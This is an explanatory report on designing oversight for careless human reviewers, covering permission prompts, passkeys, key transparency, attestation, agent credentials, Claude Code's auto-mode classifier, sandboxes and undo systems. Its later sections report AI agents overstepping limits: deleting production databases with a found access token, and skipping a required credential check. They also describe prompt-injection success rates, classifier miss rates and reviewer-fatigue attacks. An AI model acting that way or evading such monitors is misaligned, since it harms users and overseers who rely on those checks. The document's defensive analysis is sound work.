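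A consequence display is also limited by the accuracy of the software that works out the consequence. In a separate test, the monitor behind this display detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would get no warning about the rest. When the researchers used the same monitor to block one agent's actions instead of describing them, the share of unsafe effects that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

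In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) built a tool for checking factual answers that shows food scientists the evidence before the AI's answer. Users can trace each claim to a sentence in a scientific paper, correct what the system retrieved and generate the answer again. Before designing it, the researchers planted errors in an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence and watched five people use it. Participants tended to settle on the first answer they saw and to trust evidence because it was neatly organised.

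Some errors were barely visible in the tables. When someone asked why spinach is good for gout, the system looked up gout but not spinach, and the only sign of the error was a missing row.

Six people with experience in food science then tried the new tool, and some traced suspicious claims back to faulty evidence. The study was qualitative, so it can't show how many more errors people catch this way. It did identify a limit of any evidence display. Users can't notice that a fact is missing if it is in neither the retrieved evidence nor their own knowledge.

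### Rules written before the agent acts

People could also decide once, calmly, before any prompts interrupt them. In August 2026, Yan compared this approach with two others. All 113 participants supervised the same 18 actions by a simulated assistant, seven of them unrequested. One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the others to the participant. The third group set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

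| | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than per-action approval. The 14.5-point gap between standing rules and automated review wasn't reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment ended, which could have biased the result. Among participants assigned at random, however, the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was larger, at 25 points, though only 16 of them wrote rules.

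The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Those 114 rules produced 199 prompts about unrequested actions, and participants approved 133 of them. Only 15 unrequested actions went through because of an "allow" rule.

Yan's data can't show why people approved more when they had written the rules. Writing them may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Or the stricter participants may have chosen "never" and so seen fewer prompts, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the group that wrote rules let more actions through even when those blocked by "never" rules are counted.

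Before the simulation, participants had also said how they would want an assistant to handle some of these actions. In 56 cases, a participant was asked to approve an action they had earlier said the assistant should "never" take, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details. But a person who wants a firm limit has to block the action in advance, because "ask" still lets them approve it later.

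The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions, but also 11 that the task required. The task didn't need any private information, so a "never" rule for it wouldn't have blocked anything required, yet 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance which actions the rule would cover.

The automated reviewer had referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who then approved 46.1% of them. If the system had instead blocked everything it referred, none of the seven would have gone through, but it would also have blocked three of the 11 required actions. Losing those actions would be acceptable when protecting a bank account, but probably not for an assistant that is supposed to book a taxi.

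A working product would also need software to decide which rule covers which action. Yan tested a language model that sorted agents' tools by their descriptions. It would have let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule was meant to block.

Yan suggests that a system could learn narrower rules from repeated decisions. For example, it could offer to allow messages to a recipient the user has approved many times. This would mean fewer prompts, but if the user approved those messages without reading them, the rule would make a careless habit permanent.

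### Choosing when to ask

It also matters when an agent asks for confirmation. If it asks only at the end, it may have built a lot of work on an early mistake, but asking after every step wastes the user's time. Suppose a 20-step task contains one mistake at a random step, and each check takes half as long as a step. The user spots the mistake at the next check, and the agent then redoes everything from the mistake onwards.

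| When the user checks | Time spent on checks | Average work to redo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 0.5 steps | 10.5 steps | 11 steps |
| Every five steps | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps |
| After every step | 10 steps | 1 step | 11 steps |

Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a more detailed model of this trade-off in *When Should Users Check?* and tested it with 48 people. People finished tasks about 14% faster when they checked at points chosen using the model than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the model-based checks.

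Those savings disappear if the user approves every check without looking, because the mistake then survives to the end however well the designer has placed the checks. The calculation also applies only when the agent can redo the work. It can't take back an email or a payment, so the user has to approve those before the agent sends them, even if a later check would be more convenient.

### What happens if the overseer does the minimum

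A designer can find out which redesigns are safe with careless overseers by asking what happens when they do only what is easiest under each one.

| Redesigned step | The easiest route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two codes | Say that they match | The attacker gets in |
| Copy a code between devices | Type nothing | The devices don't connect |
| Number matching | Ignore the request | The login fails |
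| Answer before the AI does | Click anything, then agree with the AI | The AI's mistake stands |
| Evidence or consequence display | Approve | The action goes ahead |
| "Ask" rule | Approve | The action goes ahead |
| "Never" rule | Do nothing | The software blocks the action if it recognises it |

Copying, number matching and "never" rules work because the system refuses the action by default, and a quick tap can't override the refusal. They suit cases where software can recognise the right answer, or where the user is willing to give up a whole class of actions. Most decisions about an agent's work are neither kind, so designers will still need displays and well-timed prompts.

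The better of Hossain's two displays can still be worth using. If the difference between them is real, reviewers facing ten unsafe requests would approve about 2.4 of them instead of 3.3. But a reviewer who approves everything would let all ten through with either display, so neither can be the only safeguard where a single bad action would be disastrous.

Blocking designs have their own weakness, since people can turn them off. A user who keeps hitting a "never" rule can change it to "allow", and many Claude Code users have already written broad rules to avoid prompts. An employer can lock the settings, but then someone has to be available to handle legitimate actions that the system blocks.

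## Identity checks done by software instead of people

Number matching stops a careless tap from approving a login, but it doesn't stop phishing, because the user still has to recognise the right website. In several newer systems, software does this check and the user has nothing to compare. People still have to reset lost logins, watch for false keys and decide whose signatures to accept.

### Passkeys

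A passkey is a cryptographic key pair that replaces a password. When Ana creates one for her bank, her phone stores the private key together with the bank's web address, and gives the bank the public key. Each login then takes four steps:

1. The bank's website sends a random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the phone's passkey software, along with the address of the site that Ana has open.
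3. Ana unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN.
4. The phone signs the challenge for that address, and the bank checks the signature with the public key.

*State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) gives the example of a user who visits "g00gle.com" instead of "google.com". The device has no passkey for the fake address, so it doesn't sign the login challenge. Even if the user believes the page is real, they have no code or password to type into it. An attacker who relays the real site's challenge also fails, because the real site rejects a signature made for another address.

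*An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026) reviews the known attacks and concludes that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true". Ana still has to trust her browser to report the right address and her device to protect the key. A passkey also can't stop malware that takes over the browser after she logs in.

The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, estimates that 5 billion are in use. But Bhardwaj and Sastry surveyed the 100,000 most popular websites and found support on only 20% of the top 100 and 6.9% of the bottom half. These figures include sites whose only passkey support is a login through a company such as Google. Most major services also kept passwords as an alternative, so an attacker can target the password instead.

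### Weaker logins and lost phones

Ulqinaku, Assal and colleagues (2021), in *Is Real-time Phishing Eliminated with FIDO?*, tested such an attack on security keys, small devices that check the web address in the same way. Of the top 100 websites, 23 supported security keys, and all 23 also accepted a weaker method. The researchers built a fake Google login page that asked for the security key, ignored its response and then asked for a code from the user's phone. In a real attack, the attacker would meanwhile choose the code option on Google's own site and enter the victim's code there.

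Of 51 participants, 55% fell for the fake page and another 35% might have done so in practice. The researchers suspect that people see the extra code as extra security. The key's cryptography worked as designed, but it did not protect accounts that also accepted a code.

Some companies are therefore removing the weaker methods. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) began making passkeys the default for the work accounts it manages. After February 2027, anyone who uses text messages or phone calls as a second login step will have to register a passkey before signing in and will not be able to opt out.

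Losing a phone matters more when the user has fewer other ways to prove their identity. Some passkeys exist on only one device and are lost with it. Others sync between devices, but *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) notes that this makes the user dependent on a platform such as Apple's or Google's. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) points out that the user then has to trust how that company protects accounts, stores passkeys and controls access to them.

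If Ana loses every way of logging in, someone has to decide whether the person asking for a new passkey is really her. Suppose a company has 50,000 employees and 1% of them need this each year. The help desk gets about two requests per working day, and because nearly all are genuine, its staff are likely to stop looking closely. An attacker needs to fool only one hurried employee. Microsoft's *World Passkey Day* (2026) describes an alternative in which outside companies check a government ID and compare it with the user's face. The help desk no longer makes the decision, but the employer has to trust those companies and their software.

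An intruder who briefly has an account's password can also add a passkey of their own. Daffalla, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Maybe there's only one passkey?*, asked 31 people to secure an account after this had happened. The participants had to delete the intruder's passkey, change the password and end the intruder's open session. Nobody did all three without help, though seven were consultants who help survivors of domestic abuse with account security.

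Participants were trying to find the problem, so carelessness doesn't explain this result. Google's security check-up tool didn't cover passkeys, so many people finished it and thought the account was safe. Others assumed that changing the password would disable the passkey. The design that makes a passkey hard to steal also lets an intruder keep using one until somebody finds it in the account settings.

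### A public log of everyone's keys

Passkeys work because the bank already has Ana's public key. Messaging is harder because Ana's app has to get Ben's key from a server that might supply a false one. Ana and Ben can check for this by comparing safety numbers, but people rarely do. With key transparency, their phones check the keys against a public log instead.

The log records which key belongs to each account. Software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, called the root, is left. Changing any entry changes the root. This structure, known as a Merkle tree, allows two short proofs:

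- An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. The server sends Ana's phone Ben's key and the other hashes needed to recalculate the root. For a billion accounts, that takes only about 30 hashes.
- An append-only proof shows that a new version of the log keeps everything in the old one. The operator therefore can't insert a false key for an hour and then erase the evidence.

Neither proof shows that the key is really Ben's, because a dishonest operator could openly add a false one. Ben's phone has to catch this by regularly looking up his entry and comparing it with the keys it created. The operator might try to avoid detection by showing Ana a log with the false key and Ben a log without it. Each log would pass both proofs, so someone also has to confirm that everybody sees the same root.

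WhatsApp introduced such a log in 2023. The internet company Cloudflare later became an outside auditor, which checks that each new version of the log extends the last and signs the root. Apple added a similar system to iMessage, also in 2023. Phones check the log in the background and show an alert in the conversation if something is wrong.

Careless users could still go unprotected. At launch, Apple's check was off until the user turned it on, and WhatsApp verified a contact's key when the user opened that contact's encryption screen. A user can also dismiss an alert. But no one has to read 60 digits, and the phone can check Ben's key again whenever it changes.

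Ana now has to trust that the operator and the auditor aren't colluding, and that the app's maker hasn't tampered with the software that runs the checks. The log also ties a key to an account rather than a person, so if someone hijacks Ben's phone number and registers it on a new phone, the log will correctly show the hijacker's key. The system detects a false key only after the operator has added it, so an attacker might read some messages before Ben's phone raises the alarm. The main deterrent is that the log preserves public evidence of the attack.

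### Models that won't load without a valid signature

Software can enforce signatures on AI models in a similar way. An administrator lists the signers that an organisation accepts. Before a model runs, the loading software hashes its files, compares the results with the model's signed list of hashes and checks who signed that list. If anything is missing or wrong, the model doesn't load. Sigstore's developers offer a tool that does this on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, but it checks only the programs an administrator has marked.

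A developer can't forget to run this check, but an administrator can make it useless by accepting any signer, much as a broad standing rule makes permission prompts useless. The organisation also has to trust each accepted publisher to protect its signing key and to sign only models it has examined. Because few public models are signed, strict enforcement is practical mainly for an organisation's own models or a fully signed catalogue.

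Checks also need to be fast, because people tend to turn off slow ones. Hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025). An organisation that avoids this delay by checking only at download won't notice if an insider changes the file later.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a prototype that checks a model as it loads into the memory of the graphics chip that will run it. The prototype was up to 269 times faster than a baseline on an ordinary processor, which makes it realistic to check a model before every use. It also leaves less opportunity to swap the file between the check and the run. The prototype assumes that the computer doing the checking is secure, so an attacker who controls that computer could skip the check.

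### Hardware attestation

A customer who uses a model over the internet has no files to check. With hardware attestation, a protected processor provides evidence of what it is running:

1. The provider loads the model and its software into a part of the processor that the rest of the machine can't read or alter.
2. The processor hashes what it loaded and signs a statement containing the hashes, using a key that traces back to the chip maker.
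3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with published values for the named model and its software.
4. If they match, the customer's software sends its questions over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

The last step stops a reseller from showing a genuine statement from one machine while answering from another. If the customer's software requires this step for every connection, the reseller also can't send a fifth of the questions to a cheaper model, which the statistical tests fail to detect. The check can also identify a compressed copy, whose hash differs from the original's.

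The slowdown can be modest. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one NVIDIA chip with and without the protection. The protection reduced output by 15% with one request at a time, and by 3% with 64 requests at once, which is closer to a commercial service. A bigger obstacle is that providers have to offer attestation, someone has to publish the expected hashes, and outsiders need to be able to inspect the software those hashes identify.

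Apple already uses attestation for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it. The user makes no decision, and a server without a valid attestation can't read the request. But if a customer's software sends questions even when the attestation is missing, a dishonest provider can leave it out.

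Customers no longer have to trust the provider's claims, but they do have to trust the chip maker and whoever publishes the hashes. The hardware also has to resist tampering by the provider, who has physical access to it. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel server chips. Someone with such a key can sign false statements. An anonymous reseller might attack its own servers this way, though a large cloud company has little reason to.

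Even a perfect statement covers only the identity of the code and weights. As long as the hashes matched, the processor would sign an equally valid statement for a model that gives terrible medical advice or has a hidden backdoor. The statement might also miss a change in settings. If the approved software lets the provider cut the model's reasoning short, the provider can serve the right model and still give users much worse answers, as some resellers may have done with Gemini.

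### Credentials for agents

When an AI agent contacts a company's systems, the company may want to know whom the agent represents. Suppose Ana's agent is booking a flight. In designs such as *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent has its own key pair, and an issuer that the airline trusts signs a credential saying, for example, that the agent works for Ana and may spend up to €500. The airline sends a random challenge, the agent's software signs it, and the airline checks both signatures.

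Ana doesn't have to approve anything during this exchange, but she can still be careless beforehand by granting too much authority or giving several agents the same key. If agents share a key, the airline can't tell which one made a booking. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry survey which found that only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys.

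Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the available standards and products and found five gaps that none of them closes.

| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent | Hidden text on a web page hijacks an agent, but its credential still passes every check |
| Delegation | Ana's agent passes work to a second agent and that one to a third, and nobody can prove that Ana authorised the third one's purchase |
| Integrity of the identity | Someone runs hundreds of copies of an agent on one credential and votes with all of them |
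| Governance | A company blocks unregistered agents, so employees run them where the company can't see them |
| Running costs | Thousands of agents make constant calls, and verifying every one takes time, money and energy |

The first and most basic gap is that current methods verify credentials, such as tokens or certificates, and not the instructions the agent is following. Xu and colleagues add a test of the agent's current state, such as its context and workload, because an agent with a valid identity can still lie about its abilities in order to win work. This test can expose some false claims, but it can't show why an agent is about to act.

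Under one proposed standard, an agent's request triggers an approval prompt on its owner's phone. Otsuka and colleagues argue that this approach can't keep up with the number of requests autonomous agents make. It would also bring back the permission prompts that people approve without reading.

AI agents can also be careless with credentials. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which language models followed written instructions to check each other's credentials, and ordinary software handled only the cryptography. The best model, GPT-4.1, completed two of the three procedures in nearly every run but often failed the third. Some models lost track of data they had already received, waited indefinitely for more or misspelled parts of a credential.

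A misspelling broke the signature, so the cryptographic software rejected the credential and the mistake only caused a delay. In the one serious security failure in several hundred runs, one agent failed to prove its identity, and both agents then agreed that checking only the other agent was enough. They issued a credential, although their instructions required both checks.

The models were from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers caution that their results depend heavily on the set-up. Newer models would probably make fewer spelling mistakes. But a model that can decide to skip a check can also be persuaded to skip it, so a credential offers little protection if the model decides whether to require one. The researchers plan to have ordinary software pass along the credentials while the model decides when to start a conversation and what to share. Software could also refuse to issue anything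 until both checks succeed.

### Warning the user or blocking the connection

When an automatic check fails, the system can show a warning that the user can click through, or it can fail closed, meaning it refuses to continue. Failing closed protects careless users, but it also locks users out whenever there is a false alarm.

Suppose a browser finds 10,000 certificate problems, of which ten are real attacks, and users click through 70% of warnings, as Chrome users once did. If they click through real and false alarms at the same rate, seven attacks get past the warning. Blocking every connection would stop those seven, but it would also block 6,993 harmless visits that users would have continued, or about 1,000 for each attack stopped. With only 90 false alarms for the same ten attacks, it would block nine harmless visits for each attack stopped. Designers therefore need to reduce false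 alarms before they remove the option to continue.

Passkeys can block a login when the site's address doesn't match, because a genuine site rarely has the wrong address. Key transparency could make blocking more practical in messaging, where most changed keys just mean a new phone. If the log contains the new key and Ben's phone recognises it, the app doesn't need to alert Ana. Alerts would then be rare enough to take seriously, and an app might reasonably stop sending messages until Ana and Ben resolve the problem.

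Lockouts can be severe when nobody can undo them quickly. Browsers once let a website list the only keys they should accept from it on later visits. In 2016 the web design site Smashing Magazine changed its key, and browsers that still had the old rule stored blocked the site. Its owners couldn't fix this because the rule was on visitors' computers. Chrome later dropped the feature, partly because of the risk of such accidents.

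People also look for ways around a strict check. Otsuka and colleagues argue that blocking every agent without company credentials shuts out legitimate agents whose owners lack the means to register them. Those owners, they say, turn to unmonitored tools. They suggest requiring strong credentials only for high-risk actions. An agent could then read public web pages without registering but would need a valid credential to make a payment.

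## Automated review, sandboxes and undo for AI agents

A credential can show whom an agent works for, but not whether the agent's next command will delete the wrong files. Permission prompts rely on a person to catch such mistakes, and that person often approves without reading. Developers can reduce this reliance by having a second model review each action, restricting what the agent can access, or making its actions reversible.

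### A model that reviews each action

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. By November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the classifier reviews. Claude can read and search files without review, and can run commands that the user's narrower standing rules allow. It can also edit files inside the project, since developers can inspect those edits through version control. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project.

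The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons through the case before making a final decision. In a sample of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, the quick pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked only 0.4%. But the second step also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped.

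The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve a command, and instructions hidden on a web page can't reach it directly. But if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, the process ends. Ending it would also be safer when the user is present but careless, because these prompts appear in sessions where the agent keeps attempting risky actions. Anthropic has a stricter rule for sending code or secrets to an outside party. The classifier should never approve this, so a user who wants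 to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### How much the classifier misses

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

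An outside company, Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the project. Apollo retested the classifier, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate to expect in ordinary use.

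*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder independent test, published in April, before the August announcement of these improvements. The test used 128 requests that deliberately left the target or the risk unclear, and covered the 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because the classifier never reviews edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions. Even among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

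The 17% and the 81% are compatible because the second test used only ambiguous requests. Together with Anthropic's analysis of the classifier's misses, they suggest that the classifier is much better at recognising danger than at working out what the user has permitted.

Results on prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, vary even more. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with no review, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, which is less than one in 720, so the test shows little about what the classifier adds. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported success rates of 60–80% in August 2026, according to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Each rate comes from five runs of an attack already known to work, so these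 rates don't show how often a typical attack succeeds.

Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's data on flagged real sessions. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode, compared with 6.3% under manual approval, and the gap appeared at every level of severity.

But the safety system may not flag both kinds of session equally often. Suppose it flags one in 1,000 manual sessions but three in 1,000 auto mode sessions. The result would then reverse, with 6.3 harmful sessions per 100,000 under manual approval and 7.2 in auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. But auto mode sessions may be longer and give the agent more chances to do harm, which would bias the comparison against auto mode.

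Anthropic sells auto mode and chose the tests, so its claim that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure deserves some caution. The evidence that auto mode beats a careless overseer is still fairly strong, because paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands that it blocked. It may not beat a careful overseer, since Anthropic itself calls it "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

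### Limiting what the agent can reach

A sandbox restricts an agent's access regardless of what the agent or its overseer decides. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one in which the operating system lets commands, and any programs they start, change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved sites. Claude can work within these limits without asking for permission, which cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

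The sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. An agent with open network access could send out any password it can read, and one that can change any file could alter the system to escape the network limits.

Fewer prompts don't necessarily mean less harm, and approving the remaining ones can remove a sandbox's protection. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compares six popular coding agents. Five offer a sandbox, but the user either has to turn it on or can bypass it. For example, when a command fails inside the sandbox, the tool may offer to rerun it outside. In the researchers' tests with destructive scripts, Codex made this offer, showing the command but not the damage it would do. A user who approves out of habit runs that command without the sandbox's protection.

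A badly configured sandbox can be as dangerous as none. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database, the live one that customers depend on. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, trace the deletion to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production during a development task. They also note that permissions tend to widen over time, because each time a user chooses "always allow", the agent gains a permission that is never removed.

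Approved connections are also a weak point. According to Anthropic's documentation, an agent in a sandbox that allows any outgoing traffic can leak whatever it can read. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company revised its designs because of failures along permitted routes.

Secrets are safest when the agent never has them. In the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox, so even a completely hijacked agent has no credential to steal. A separate program checks each request, for example to confirm that the agent is pushing code only to the permitted branch, and then attaches the real credential.

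### Trying a change before keeping it

A sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it, which the agent needs to change. The YoloFS filesystem, from the same researchers who collected the 290 reports of file damage, makes those changes provisional. When an agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS leaves the original alone and records the change separately. The agent sees its own version of the files and can keep working. At the end the user sees what changed and either commits the changes to the real files or discards them, and the agent can't commit them itself.

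YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command did. The YoloFS researchers tested Claude on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. In eight, Claude noticed the damage and went back to an earlier snapshot. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal. For example, when a script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, Claude took this to be part of the job. The user could still have discarded the changes in these three tasks, but a careless user would have committed them.

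Reviewing once at the end also means fewer prompts. *Aegis OS* (2026) reports 94% fewer in 50 simulated tasks, with a single approval covering 29 earlier steps. But because that approval covers the whole task, giving it without checking can do more damage than carelessly approving one step.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that gives this decision to software. Caper runs each command in an isolated container with no network access and records what happened. A separate model reads a short report of the effects and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. In one test, a user asked for a database migration, and the command also dropped three tables. The command looked routine, but the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so Caper blocked it.

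Wu and colleagues compared several systems on 682 development tasks with a built-in danger, such as leaking a credential, and on 102 tasks where a tool secretly destroyed a file.

| System | Harm in development tasks | Harm in hidden-damage tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% |

The auto mode figures come from a set-up that ran the agent and the classifier on models from two other companies, so they don't measure the product Anthropic ships. But when the researchers replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper and kept the same models, harm in the hidden-damage tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Seeing a report of each command's effects clearly helped the reviewer, and it also reduced false rejections. Without the report, Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of harmless commands that looked identical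 to harmful ones, and with it only 1.0%.

Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the hidden-damage tasks, so an outside test might be less favourable. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who knew about Caper, and such an attacker could write a tool that behaves well until the check is over.

### Delays and limits for what can't be undone

On the development tasks, YoloFS did no better than having no approval at all, partly because restoring files can't take back a credential the agent has already sent. Snapshots can't undo emails or payments either. YoloFS therefore asks the user before an agent reads a sensitive file, such as a login key, and denies access if nobody answers in time. This protects users who ignore the question, but not those who say yes without reading it.

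Changes on another company's servers can be undone only if that company makes it possible. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that an agent misread a routine task and caused a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes what appears to be the same incident from the perspective of Railway, the hosting company. The agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to order the deletion.

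Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind, but its API, which the agent used, deleted data immediately. The token also gave access to the customer's entire account, far more than the work required. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

A delay helps only if someone notices the problem in time. In the file-damage reports where this was known, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The true share who notice is probably lower, since people rarely report damage they haven't seen.

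A spending limit caps the loss from an agent's payments even if the user approves every one. The limit has to apply to total spending, because an agent limited to €50 per payment can still spend €5,000 in 100 payments. The same approach works for the number of emails an agent can send or database rows it can change in an hour.

### What should still reach a person

If people's attention is limited, asking them to review every action can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulation. A model gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score, and actions above a threshold go to a reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%.

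| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if every action goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If too few actions go to the reviewer, the scoring model lets dangerous ones through, but too many tire the reviewer. An attacker can exploit this fatigue by hiding one bad action among harmless ones. Suppose the reviewer's limit, C, is 25 reviews and the attacker adds 50 harmless actions. If the system sends 88% of those to the reviewer, that makes 44 reviews, 19 past the limit, and the attack succeeds about 40% of the time. If it sends only 26%, the reviewer is still fresh and the attack fails.

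No people took part in this simulation, and the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The best shares in the table shouldn't guide a real system, because Turan chose mostly difficult actions and guessed the rate of fatigue. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, as Anthropic's paid testers did early in their sessions. The simulation is more useful as an argument for considering how each prompt weakens the review of later ones.

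Designers then have to decide which actions need an approval prompt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a practitioner's advice to let an agent do a type of action without asking once people approve it unchanged about 95% of the time, but always to ask before irreversible actions. The exception is sensible, but the 95% threshold is risky. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so a careless overseer's approvals would soon let an agent take almost any reversible action without asking.

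*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, always asks the user before an agent submits a job. In its normal mode, it also asks before an agent writes outside the user's working folders. One reason is that an agent able to edit its own settings could give itself more permissions. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed companies for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production* and found similar exceptions. One engineer still checked every action on production infrastructure by hand, and another set auto mode to stop approving messages to other people.

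Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay at least partly involved, because some of what determines whether an action is acceptable is known only to the user. The results on ambiguous requests support this argument. They also note that all 21 deployed systems they studied in April 2026 kept people involved, though this is weaker evidence now that auto mode is the default in one of the best-known systems.

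When the user's intention is unclear, a specific question may work better than a request for approval. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to delete branches on the shared server after a user asked it to "clean up old branches". The agent could have asked, "Your own branches, the shared ones or both?" The user couldn't answer that by just clicking yes, although a careless user could still pick an answer at random.

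### A database agent with an overseer who approves everything

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its production database, and the agent requests approval for 10,000 actions a year. Ten of those actions are bad. Eight would destroy data, at a cost of $250,000 each, and two would leak customer records, at $1 million each. The company will accept an expected loss of $50,000 a year. These figures are invented, but the same calculation works with real ones.

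The overseer approves everything, so the detection rate in the expected-harm formula is zero. The company adds four safeguards in turn:

- Automated review misses 17% of bad actions, as in Anthropic's set of real cases. Its blocks are final, so the overseer can't approve a blocked action.
- The database keeps deleted or overwritten data for 48 hours. Someone notices 90% of the damage in time, and restoring the data costs $5,000. The average loss falls to 0.9 × $5,000 + 0.1 × $250,000 = $29,500.
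- The agent can't read most customer records and can connect only to approved servers, which stops 95% of the remaining leaks.
- A limit on how many rows the agent can change in an hour reduces the cost of damage that nobody notices in time from $250,000 to $50,000. The average loss falls to $9,500.

| Safeguards in place | Destroyed data | Leaks | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts only | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
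| + automated review | $340,000 | $340,000 | $680,000 |
| + 48-hour undo | $40,000 | $340,000 | $380,000 |
| + restricted data and network | $40,000 | $17,000 | $57,000 |
| + limit on changes | $13,000 | $17,000 | $30,000 |

The finished design is safe by the company's standard even when the overseer is careless. For comparison, an overseer who caught nine in ten bad actions, with no other safeguards, would leave an expected loss of $400,000.

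The result depends on the automated review. If the overseer could approve blocked actions, the review would add nothing and expected harm would be $176,000. If the review missed 81%, as it did with ambiguous requests, expected harm would be about $143,000. Both amounts exceed the company's limit, though the other three safeguards would still remove 96% of the original harm.

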